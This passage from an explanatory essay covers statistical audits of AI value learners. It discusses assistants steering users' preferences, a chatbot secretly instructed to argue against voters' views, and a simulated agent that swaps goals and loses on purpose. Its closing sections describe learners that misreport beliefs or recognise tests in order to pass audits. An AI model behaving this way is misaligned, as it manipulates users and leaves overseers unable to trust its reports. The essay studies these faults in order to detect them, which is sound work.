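The martingale rule still holds, because those three numbers are beliefs about three different propositions. The rule applies to one proposition at a time, such as "Maria will want a meal plan in week two". The assistant's belief in that proposition starts at 0.81 and stays there until evidence arrives. If the assistant checks after a week, it has a 90% chance of finding that Maria still wants the plan, which raises the belief to 0.9, and a 10% chance of finding that she doesn't, which lowers it to 0. The average of those two outcomes, weighted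 by their probabilities, is 0.81, the same as the starting belief.

An auditor who mistook 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for a single belief stream would find excess movement of 0.17 in two weeks, or about 0.09 per change. That is more than six times the average for the geopolitical forecasters, even though the assistant has made no error.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for beliefs about a changing person. At each step, the assistant first works out how the person's preferences may have changed since the last conversation, then updates on what the person has said or done. Only the updating step has to leave the belief unchanged on average. An auditor testing the assistant's beliefs about what the person currently wants would need to record those beliefs between the two steps.

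People's wants change often enough for this to matter. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences before and afterwards on a seven-point scale. After 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of that movement may come from people answering surveys inconsistently, but a three-point shift on several questions at once is large.

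The same researchers tested whether language models keep up with such changes. They generated six-month chat histories for 360 simulated users, in which a life event changed some of the user's preferences and the user mentioned the event without stating the new preferences. Models then had to choose which of five replies suited the user best. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies suited the old one. If errors were spread evenly, models would choose that reply in 25% of their wrong answers, but all 25 models chose it more often. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history, which partly explains the low accuracy. But the models' tendency to choose replies that suited outdated preferences suggests that they often fail to change their beliefs when they should, which would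 produce a flat belief stream.

An audit therefore has to specify the person, the date and the proposition. "The user likes the blinds closed" is too vague if two people share the room, or if the user likes them closed only while working at a screen. *Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, distinguishes a question about a general preference, such as whether the user likes the blinds shut on sunny afternoons, from one about the present situation ("Are you working on the screen right now?"). It also notes that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions. In that case there is no fact for the assistant's belief to be about, and an auditor would do better to ask the assistant to predict which action the user will choose on a particular day.

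### Forecasts that make themselves true

Fixing the date doesn't solve the problem if the assistant can change what the person will want by then. Suppose that on Monday half of all users want quick dinners. The assistant promotes quick dinners all week and converts a fifth of the others, so by Sunday 60% want them.

As with the robot that planned to ask its tired owner on Friday, the drift test catches the assistant only if its Monday forecast for Sunday ignores the plan. In that case, the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on average. Whether or not the test catches the assistant, its final beliefs can be perfectly accurate, because it has made them true.

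An auditor can detect the effect of leading questions by later finding out what users wanted. When the careless assistant in the first example reached a belief of 0.75, only 60% of those users really wanted the plan, so the auditor would notice the error. Adding the true outcome to the end of a belief stream doesn't expose the problem when the assistant has caused that outcome.

Forecasters have long faced a version of this problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, defines performative prediction as a situation in which a prediction can change reality. That change can make the prediction wrong or make it come true. For example, a warning about a traffic jam can prevent the jam by sending drivers elsewhere. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed this effect would invalidate any authoritative economic forecast.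 Others replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, as long as a small change in the prediction never changes the outcome abruptly.

Suppose an assistant predicts that a user will want quick dinners with probability $p$, and acting on that prediction makes the actual probability $0.3+0.4p$. A prediction of 0.3 would be too low, because the actual probability would be 0.42. A prediction of 0.5 would be right, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

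With more suggestible users, the actual probability might equal $p$. Every prediction would then be right, and the assistant could pick whichever one suited it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass strict calibration tests, though such predictions are not always desirable.

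### Which version of a person should count

Whether it is wrong to change someone's wants is a separate question from whether an assistant's beliefs are accurate. Carroll and colleagues study it with a model in which a person's reward function can change at every step, either by itself or because of what the AI does. Their examples involve four people:

- **Alice** asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.
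- **Bob** doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more.
- **Charlie** uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences when he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, even though he might have come to question them himself.
- **Derek**, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it.

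The original Bob rates the first conspiracy theory at −100, but the new Bob rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will gain by showing him conspiracy theories if it has at least three chances to show him something. The paper proves a more general result for cases where the AI can permanently change a person's reward function. If the AI's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it ever could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to make the change.

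Limiting how far ahead the AI plans is not a reliable remedy. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so an AI that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose wants the AI should serve, and find a serious flaw in each.

| The AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
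| The person's wants at each moment | It pays to change them, as with Bob |
| Their wants at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Their wants at the start | The AI may stop Charlie from changing, or make Derek miserable |
| The wants they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those wants, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Their wants at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how these develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
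| Their wants now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of wants that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every version of the person, by acting only if all of them prefer the result to having the AI do nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

They argue that existing training methods implicitly assume one of these answers. Recommender systems trained on clicks serve what people want at each moment. Chatbots trained on ratings come closer to serving what people want at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

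The analysis assumes that the AI knows exactly what each version of the person wants and how its actions will change the person, so neither better learning nor a test of whether an AI's beliefs are rational can settle the dispute. The paper also notes that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems objectionable in one story and desirable in another. An auditor who measured an assistant's influence perfectly would still have to decide whether a change in someone's diet, for example, resulted from education or manipulation.

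Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI influences someone if that person's wants develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be hard to define for a real system, but an experiment can approximate it with a comparison group.

### How much chatbots change opinions

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran such an experiment with 3,160 registered voters in three American states, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's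 users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations from the covert argument, compared with 0.36 from the open conversation.

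This is partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never encountered basic income in their conversations. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard the chatbot's arguments at least once. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

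Timing probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while people might have heard the covert arguments weeks before they were measured. In a related experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The conversation moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect fell to 0.101 three weeks later. If the 21 points faded at a similar rate, the open conversation would still have had a much larger effect than the covert arguments.

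Other experiments with open conversations also found clear effects:

- Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.
- A team led by Hause Lin found in 2025 that a chat of about six minutes could move support for an American presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.
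- *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but didn't make them more confident even when the AI was trying to.

All these chatbots had instructions to influence people, so the experiments measure chatbots' ability to do so, not how often a value learner would try. Most of the experiments also concern politics, and people may be easier or harder to sway on everyday choices such as what to have for dinner.

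The weakness of covert persuasion is only partly reassuring about value learners. An assistant that asks people what they want is already discussing their preferences, so it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. If it began to argue for one answer, the exchange would resemble the open conversation in the experiment more than the passing remarks.

An auditor would also struggle to find small effects. A push of 1 point is less than a tenth of the drift from the leading question in the first example, and *HorizonBench* suggests that ordinary life changes people's preferences far more noticeably. Without a comparison group, an auditor would have little chance of distinguishing the assistant's influence from everything else that happened to its users.

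### What current assistants record

To run any of these tests, an auditor needs a record of an assistant's beliefs about its users. The research system described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) probably comes closest to keeping one. It watches what a person does on their computer and writes statements about them. Each statement has a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a decay score, which affects how readily the system retrieves the statement as it gets older.

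Eighteen people let the system read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate overall, and 100% of those with the highest confidence. The confidence scores are therefore informative, but they would be awkward to treat as a series of beliefs, because the system rewrites its statements as evidence arrives. In one example, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" had a confidence of 6. After the user sent a colleague some recipes during a meeting, the system replaced it with "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. A martingale test can't use the rise from 6 to 10, because the two scores are for different propositions.

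The system also treats users' reactions to its suggestions as evidence about the users, so its choice of suggestions affects what it learns. A user who approves a well-presented suggestion may be swayed by the presentation, much as Maria may be swayed by a leading question.

*HabitusMem* stores more detail about each belief but no probabilities. It records a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and whether the user has since changed or withdrawn it. These details would help an auditor separate a real change of preference from a change in the assistant's opinion. However, the system writes a new set of records to suit each request, so a belief can disappear because it isn't relevant to the latest question.

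Widely used assistants keep simpler records. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 update in which ChatGPT summarises a user's preferences, projects and constraints from past chats and revises the text as time passes. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers.

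Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps short text files, sorted by topic, that users can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. This protects privacy, but it also means the files will usually contain nothing about some of the values an auditor would most want to follow.

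Sentences in a memory file can show that an assistant has changed its mind about a user, but not that its belief rose from 60% to 70%. An auditor could ask the assistant for a probability at fixed intervals, always for the same person, date and proposition. The answers would form a usable belief stream, although they might not match the beliefs the assistant acts on.

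## A worked audit of simulated value learners

Simulation is a good way to find out which tests catch which faults, because the auditor knows the simulated learner's faults in advance and can read all of its beliefs. An auditor of a real assistant sees only the beliefs the assistant records or states. The audit below is an invented illustration, not a published experiment, and its results follow from arithmetic.

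*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a method for measuring how further training changes a language model's behaviour. Kaplan first compared two samples from the same unchanged model, to check that the method found no difference, and then tried it on models he had trained on known proportions of harmful advice. An audit of value learners similarly needs an honest learner that should pass and faulty ones that should fail.

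### Five learners

Four of the learners are versions of the child who has to choose between banking and medicine, where banking is the easier career to do well in. Here, her mother always knows which career is right for her, and in half of all families that career is banking. Her father says "banker" whichever career is right. The auditor records how strongly the child believes that banking is right before and after she has the chance to ask.

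- **The honest child** asks her mother. She knows that her father gives everyone the same answer, so if she had to ask him, her belief would stay at 1/2.
- **The steering child** asks her father. She believes whatever she hears from the parent she asks.
- **The silent child** reasons as well as the honest child but never asks anyone.
- **The forecasting child** acts exactly like the steering child, but the number she reports is the probability that she will end up concluding "banker".
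- **The chess player** is the agent that swaps its two possible goals before a coin toss and then loses on purpose. Its recorded belief is that it should help white to win.

The last two columns of the table come from experiments in which the auditor chooses the learner's actions. The auditor makes each child ask her mother in some runs and her father in others, and makes the chess player keep its goals in some runs and swap them in others.

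| Learner | Belief before and after | Drift test | Excess-movement test | Average conclusion under each imposed policy | Opposite conclusions in the same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest child | 1/2, then 0 or 1 | Passes | Passes | 1/2 and 1/2 | Never |
| Steering child | 1/2, then 1 | Fails | Passes | 1/2 and 1 | In half of cases |
| Silent child | 1/2, then 1/2 | Passes | Passes | 1/2 and 1/2 | Never |
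| Forecasting child | 1, then 1 | Passes | Passes | 1/2 and 1 | In half of cases |
| Chess player | 1/2, then 0 or 1 | Passes | Passes | 1/2 and 1/2 | In every case |

### Tests on the belief stream

The steering child's belief goes from 1/2 to 1 in every family. Excess movement is zero for any move that starts at 1/2, so the test does not detect this change.

An auditor can catch her quickly with the drift test. An honest child who starts at 1/2 would conclude "banker" in five independent families in a row with probability 1/32, or about 3%. After five families, an auditor looking for a push towards banking can therefore reject the hypothesis that she is honest. An auditor equally worried about a push towards medicine needs a sixth family, because six identical answers of either kind have probability 2/64, also about 3%.

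With so few cases, counting the possibilities exactly is better than using the normal approximation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library for comparing language models that does this for samples of up to 12 by listing every possible pattern of plus and minus signs. The starting belief also matters, because an honest child who started at 0.9 would conclude "banker" five times in a row 59% of the time.

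The Martingale Score is undefined here, since the starting beliefs don't vary. Suppose instead that half the families live in a town where banking is right for 30% of children and half in a town where it is right for 70%, and that each child starts with the correct figure. The steering child's belief still ends at 1 in both towns, so it rises by 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. This gives a Martingale Score of −1 and an average excess movement of 0.08. Both numbers would be signs of a problem, but the problem would look like overreaction to evidence rather than a bias towards banking.

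Running several tests also gives an auditor several chances of a false alarm. Sture Holm's correction, one of those in Chandrahas's library, multiplies the smallest probability by the number of tests. With four tests, the steering child's probability rises from 1/32 to 1/8, and the auditor needs seven families instead of five to get it below 5%.

The silent child passes because her beliefs never move. Her total movement is zero, far below the total of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for the excess-movement test. The auditor can still expose her reluctance to learn by making her ask her mother, which reduces her uncertainty from 1/4 to 0. She would be easier to catch if she were less consistent and asked only when she guessed that her mother would say "banker". Her belief would then rise to 1 in half of all families and stay at 1/2 in the rest, an average rise of 0.25.

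### Forecasting one's own conclusion

The forecasting child is harder to catch. Like the household robot that had already decided to ask on Friday, she reports a forecast of her own final belief, and such a forecast is always a martingale. Let $C$ be 1 if she ends up concluding "banker" and 0 if she doesn't. At each time $t$, she reports

$$M_t=P(C=1\mid\text{history up to }t,\ \text{her plan}).$$

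The one-line proof for ordinary beliefs applies as long as she correctly predicts her own behavior, even if she plans to ask whichever parent will give the convenient answer.

*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses the same property to check whether successive forecasts of one future quantity change as they should, whatever method produced them. The check makes sense for forecasters who can't influence the quantity. But the forecasting child chooses her own conclusion, so passing shows only that she predicts herself well.

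A small change to the procedure exposes the child. Suppose a coin toss decides which parent she will ask, and the auditor records her belief before the toss and again when she learns the result. If the toss sends her to her father, she will certainly conclude "banker", and if it sends her to her mother, she will conclude it half the time. She therefore reports a 0.75 probability of "banker" before the toss and either 1 or 0.5 after it. The two later values average 0.75, so the drift test still finds nothing. But the toss contains no information about which career is right, so an honest child's belief would not change. The auditor can detect this change in a single family, without averaging.

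This check works only if the learner reports the change. The steering child behaves the same way but reports 1/2 until she hears an answer, so she would pass the check.

### Choosing the learner's actions

Comparing average conclusions under different policies catches both the steering child and the forecasting child. They conclude "banker" in half of all families when the auditor sends them to their mothers, and in every family when the auditor sends them to their fathers. Armstrong and colleagues use this difference between average conclusions in their theory and call it $D$.

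The auditor should randomly assign which parent each child asks. If the children chose, those who asked their fathers might come from different kinds of families than those who asked their mothers. Letting some children choose is also useful, because random assignment shows only that a child's conclusion depends on whom she asks. A child who could rig her conclusion but picks a parent at random is less worrying than one who always picks her father.

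The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Armstrong and colleagues calculate $D$ with the learner's own probabilities, whereas an auditor can measure only what happens in real families. A child who sincerely believes her father is reliable would produce the same result as a cunning one, so the auditor would be right to object to both learning processes but couldn't infer a motive. Second, a value of zero for one pair of policies proves nothing about policies the auditor didn't think to try.

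The chess player passes this comparison as well, since it ends up with each goal half the time whether or not it makes the swap. The auditor can catch it only by running the same game twice with the same coin toss, once with the swap and once without. The chess player ends up certain of opposite goals in the two runs. If it had been learning a fixed fact, it would have to be wrong in at least one of them.

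An honest learner can also end paired runs with different beliefs, because some actions produce more evidence than others. An honest child is certain after asking her mother and still at 1/2 after asking her father, but she shouldn't become confident of opposite answers. When two runs of one case are each at least 95% sure of opposite answers, one of them is at least 95% sure of the wrong answer. A well-calibrated learner makes that mistake in at most 5% of runs under each policy, so such contradictions should occur in at most 10% of pairs. Under honest learning, the probability that the auditor's first two pairs both show such a contradiction is at most 1%.

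The auditor has to count the contradictions directly. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results that Chandrahas's library includes, compares how many pairs change in each direction. The swap turns "white" into "black" as often as the reverse, so the test would find no difference between the policies even though every answer changed.

Paired runs are easy in a simulation but nearly impossible with people, because an assistant can't ask Maria a leading question, erase her memory of it, and then ask her a neutral one. It can ask different people different questions, but this yields only averages, which reveal no problem in the chess player's case.

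### How many cases an audit needs

The steering child is easy to catch because she pushes her belief as far as it will go. A real learner might be harder to catch, concluding "banker" in only 60% of families when banking is right in 50%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two language models, and similar reasoning applies to the number of families needed here.

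Suppose a learner starts at 1/2, always ends at 0 or 1, and has a push of size $d$, so that it concludes "banker" with probability $1/2+d$. For an 80% chance of detecting the push with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent cases must be about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\times\tfrac12+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac14-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 multiplies the standard deviation of an honest learner's conclusion to set the threshold for rejection. The 0.84 multiplies the standard deviation of a pushed learner's conclusion to add the margin that gives an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. The formula gives 47 cases for a push of 20 percentage points, 194 for 10 points and 783 for 5 points. Halving the push roughly quadruples the number of cases. Detecting a push of 1 point, the effect that Velez and colleagues estimated for eight weeks of covert persuasion, would take about 19,600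 cases.

The same normal approximation closely matches Augenblick and Rabin's simulations for a prior that is 10 points too high. It predicts that the drift test will detect the error in 10%, 19% and 52% of samples of 10, 30 and 100 streams, compared with 11%, 20% and 52% in the simulations.

The calculation works even if beliefs never reach certainty. An auditor would need about 29 users to detect the average rise of 0.125 that the leading question about meal plans produced.

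Comparing two policies takes more cases than testing for drift. The drift test compares the learner's conclusions with its own starting belief, which the auditor knows exactly. Comparing policies requires estimating two averages, each with its own random error. To detect a difference of 10 points, the auditor needs about 390 cases for each policy, or 780 in total.

Pairing the runs greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose that sending a child to her father instead of her mother changes her conclusion from "doctor" to "banker" in a tenth of families and has no effect in the rest. Six changes in the same direction are enough to reject at the 5% level, and 78 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six, so the test needs 156 runs instead of 780.

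### When cases are not independent

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. An auditor who asks an assistant 100 questions about one user doesn't have 100 independent cases, since an assistant that misjudges the user's attitude to cooking will probably make related mistakes about shopping and eating out. If the changes in belief for any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions contain as much information as

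$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 questions count as about 9. However many questions the auditor adds, a single user can never count as more than 10 cases.

Adding users is therefore better than adding questions. With this correlation, the auditor could detect a 10-point push by asking one question about each of 194 users, 10 questions about each of 37, or 100 questions about each of 22 (2,200 questions in total).

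Miller found that ignoring this problem can make ordinary language-model tests look much more precise than they are. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was only about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Kaplan avoids this mistake by counting 30 questions with six paraphrases each as 30 cases instead of 180.

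Reading each child's belief ten times would hardly reduce the number of families the auditor needs, because nearly all the variation in the families above comes from what the mothers say. Miller shows that averaging several answers to each question reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation between questions.

### Betting against the learner

The sample sizes above assume that the auditor chooses the number of cases in advance and tests once at the end. Someone monitoring an assistant in use will want to check the results as they arrive. But if the auditor runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after every case and stops at the first rejection, even a perfectly honest learner will eventually fail. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56%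 admitted to a milder version of this, checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Glenn Shafer, 2019) describes an alternative called testing by betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and treats the learner's belief as a price. When the belief is 1/2, a ticket costs 50p, and its later value is the learner's updated belief in pounds. If the beliefs form a martingale, the price is fair and no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. If the auditor still multiplies the £1 many times over, that is evidence that the learner's beliefs don't form a martingale.

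In general, each change in belief multiplies the auditor's wealth by

$$1+\lambda_t(p_{t+1}-p_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The auditor has to choose $\lambda_t$ before the belief changes, and may not risk more than the current wealth. This makes $\lambda_t$ an instrument. Betting on a rise in every case corresponds to the drift test, while betting that beliefs will move towards 1/2 corresponds to the excess-movement test. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) studies bets of this kind against forecasters whose errors should average zero at each step.

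Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if the bets are fair, the probability that a bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1/20, however long the betting continues. The auditor can therefore check their wealth after every case and stop if it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting an honest learner.

Suppose the auditor suspects a push of 10 points towards "banker", from 1/2 to 0.6. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the fastest-growing bet multiplies wealth by how much more probable each result is under the suspected push than under honest learning. That is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for "banker" and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for "doctor". Because successive results multiply, the auditor should look at the average growth of the logarithm, which is

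$$0.6\ln1.2+0.4\ln0.8\approx0.0201$$

per case. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so at this average rate, the wealth reaches £20 after about 149 cases.

That is lower than the 194 cases for the ordinary test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The number of cases varies a lot from one audit to the next, and for an 80% chance of reaching £20 the auditor should allow for roughly 220. The bet also detects a push in only one direction. An auditor who wants to be able to stop early has to allow for slightly more cases, and benefits most when the push is larger than expected. Against the steering child, the cautious bet above would reach £20 after 17 families. Staking everything on "banker" each time would turn £1 into £32 after five families, but would lose everything at the first family where the child concluded "doctor".

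A bet can be too large even when it stakes less than everything. If the true push is 5 points and the auditor bets as if it were 10, the average growth is slightly below zero, so the evidence never accumulates. The right bet would reach £20 in about 600 cases. Ramdas and colleagues recommend dividing the money between several bets. An auditor who doesn't know the size of the push can put 50p on a 5-point push and 50p on a 10-point push. If the true push is 5 points, the successful half must grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 740 cases, modestly more than the right bet alone.

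Dividing the money among bets also helps when the bets depend on one another. The auditor may multiply the results of successive bets only if each bet is fair given everything that happened before it. When an assistant updates 100 beliefs about one user at once, the bets on those beliefs don't meet this condition. Averaging their results is valid however strong the dependence, and the auditor can then multiply the averages across successive users.

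Shafer gives the example of a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to predict rainfall or temperature. A critic can still bet against each forecast as it comes and carry the winnings forward. Similarly, an auditor could bet against an assistant whose questions about its user change from week to week. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses betting tests that remain valid even when the auditor selects each new case based on earlier results, so an auditor who made money on leading questions could concentrate on those.

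### Betting on what the learner would gain

The auditor cannot determine which direction to bet in from any of these methods. Augenblick and Rabin's instrument for motivated beliefs also requires guessing which answer the learner favours. For a value learner, the auditor can instead calculate what the learner would gain from each answer and use that as the instrument. In the gridworld that Armstrong and colleagues used, an agent that has asked the father can earn 9.7 if the banker's reward function is correct and 0.7 if the doctor's is. The agent therefore gains 9 more from "banker" than from "doctor", and the auditor can calculate this before the agent hears any answer.

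This instrument is most useful when the answer that earns the learner more credit differs between cases. Suppose half of all homes have a freezer full of ready meals, which makes quick dinners easier for a household robot to serve well, and the other half have a programmable oven, which makes elaborate dinners easier. The robot pushes its belief 10 points towards whichever answer earns it more credit. Its belief in "quick" rises by 0.1 on average in homes with a freezer and falls by 0.1 in homes with an oven, so the average change in the drift test is zero. If the auditor instead sets the instrument to +1 in homes with a freezer and −1 in homes with an oven, its product with the change in belief averages 0.1 in both groups. The test then needs about 194 homes, as it would for an ordinary 10-point push.

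The same instrument helps distinguish steering from a wrong prior. If the designers merely underestimated how many people like quick dinners, the robot's belief in "quick" will rise equally in both groups. These rises will cancel out because they count positively in one group and negatively in the other.

There could still be an innocent explanation. People who fill their freezers with ready meals probably do prefer quick dinners. If the designers overlooked this, an honest robot's belief in that preference would rise in exactly the homes where quick dinners earn the robot more credit. The auditor can rule this out by deciding at random which answer earns more credit in each home. The credit is then unrelated to what the owner wants, so an honest robot's beliefs can't depend on it. Random incentives are therefore the most direct way to test the original suspicion that the learner moves towards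 answers that are easier to satisfy.

A robot that forecasts its own conclusion could still pass if it knew its incentives before the record began, because they would already have influenced its first report. The auditor should therefore compare the two groups' beliefs as well as the changes in those beliefs. Neither comparison would catch the chess player. Which goal is easier for it depends on the side it plays, and the same coin flip decides both its side and its goal, so there is no incentive for the auditor to measure before the flip.

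### What a real audit may lack

The audit of the five learners relies on things that an auditor of a deployed assistant might not have. The most basic is a record of the assistant's beliefs as probabilities about fixed propositions, which current assistants don't keep. The audit also needs many independent cases. A large company has enough users for any of the sample sizes above, but an assistant that serves one household would have to run for years to collect them. Simulated users can supply the missing cases, as long as they respond to the assistant as real people would. If the simulated users never say "yes" out of politeness, the audit will miss the harm that leading questions do.

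The learner's reports also have to be honest. If the steering child learned how the drift test works, she could prepare for a career in banking after hearing her father's answer but keep reporting 1/2. She would then get the same result as the silent child on every test of her belief stream. Kaplan argues that a model's description of itself is poor evidence of whether training has changed it, because the same altered parameters produce the description.

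One of Kaplan's experiments shows that a model's answers can mislead even without a deliberate attempt to deceive. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased, in line with changes in its internal activity. An auditor should therefore record beliefs with reasoning both on and off, and compare them with what the learner does. Kaplan also warns that a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them can defeat any measurement of its behaviour. He found no sign that this had affected his results, but couldn't rule it out.

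Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if the auditor could find out from the mother which career was right and add it to the end of each record. The steering child and the forecasting child are both certain of "banker", and a Bayesian with a correct model of the evidence can't be certain and wrong, so a single family where medicine was right would expose either of them. Half the families are like that. The chess player would be wrong every time. The excess-movement test would catch all three, but the drift test would miss the steering child if the auditor looked only at the whole record, because the child's average belief would rise from 1/2 to 1 and then fall back to 1/2.

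For real users, the closest equivalent would be a long, careful interview about what they want, conducted by someone other than the assistant. The interviews could be limited to a random sample of users, but they would have to happen before the assistant had time to change the users' minds. Even then, the silent child would pass, because banking is right in half of all families and she never claims to know more than that.
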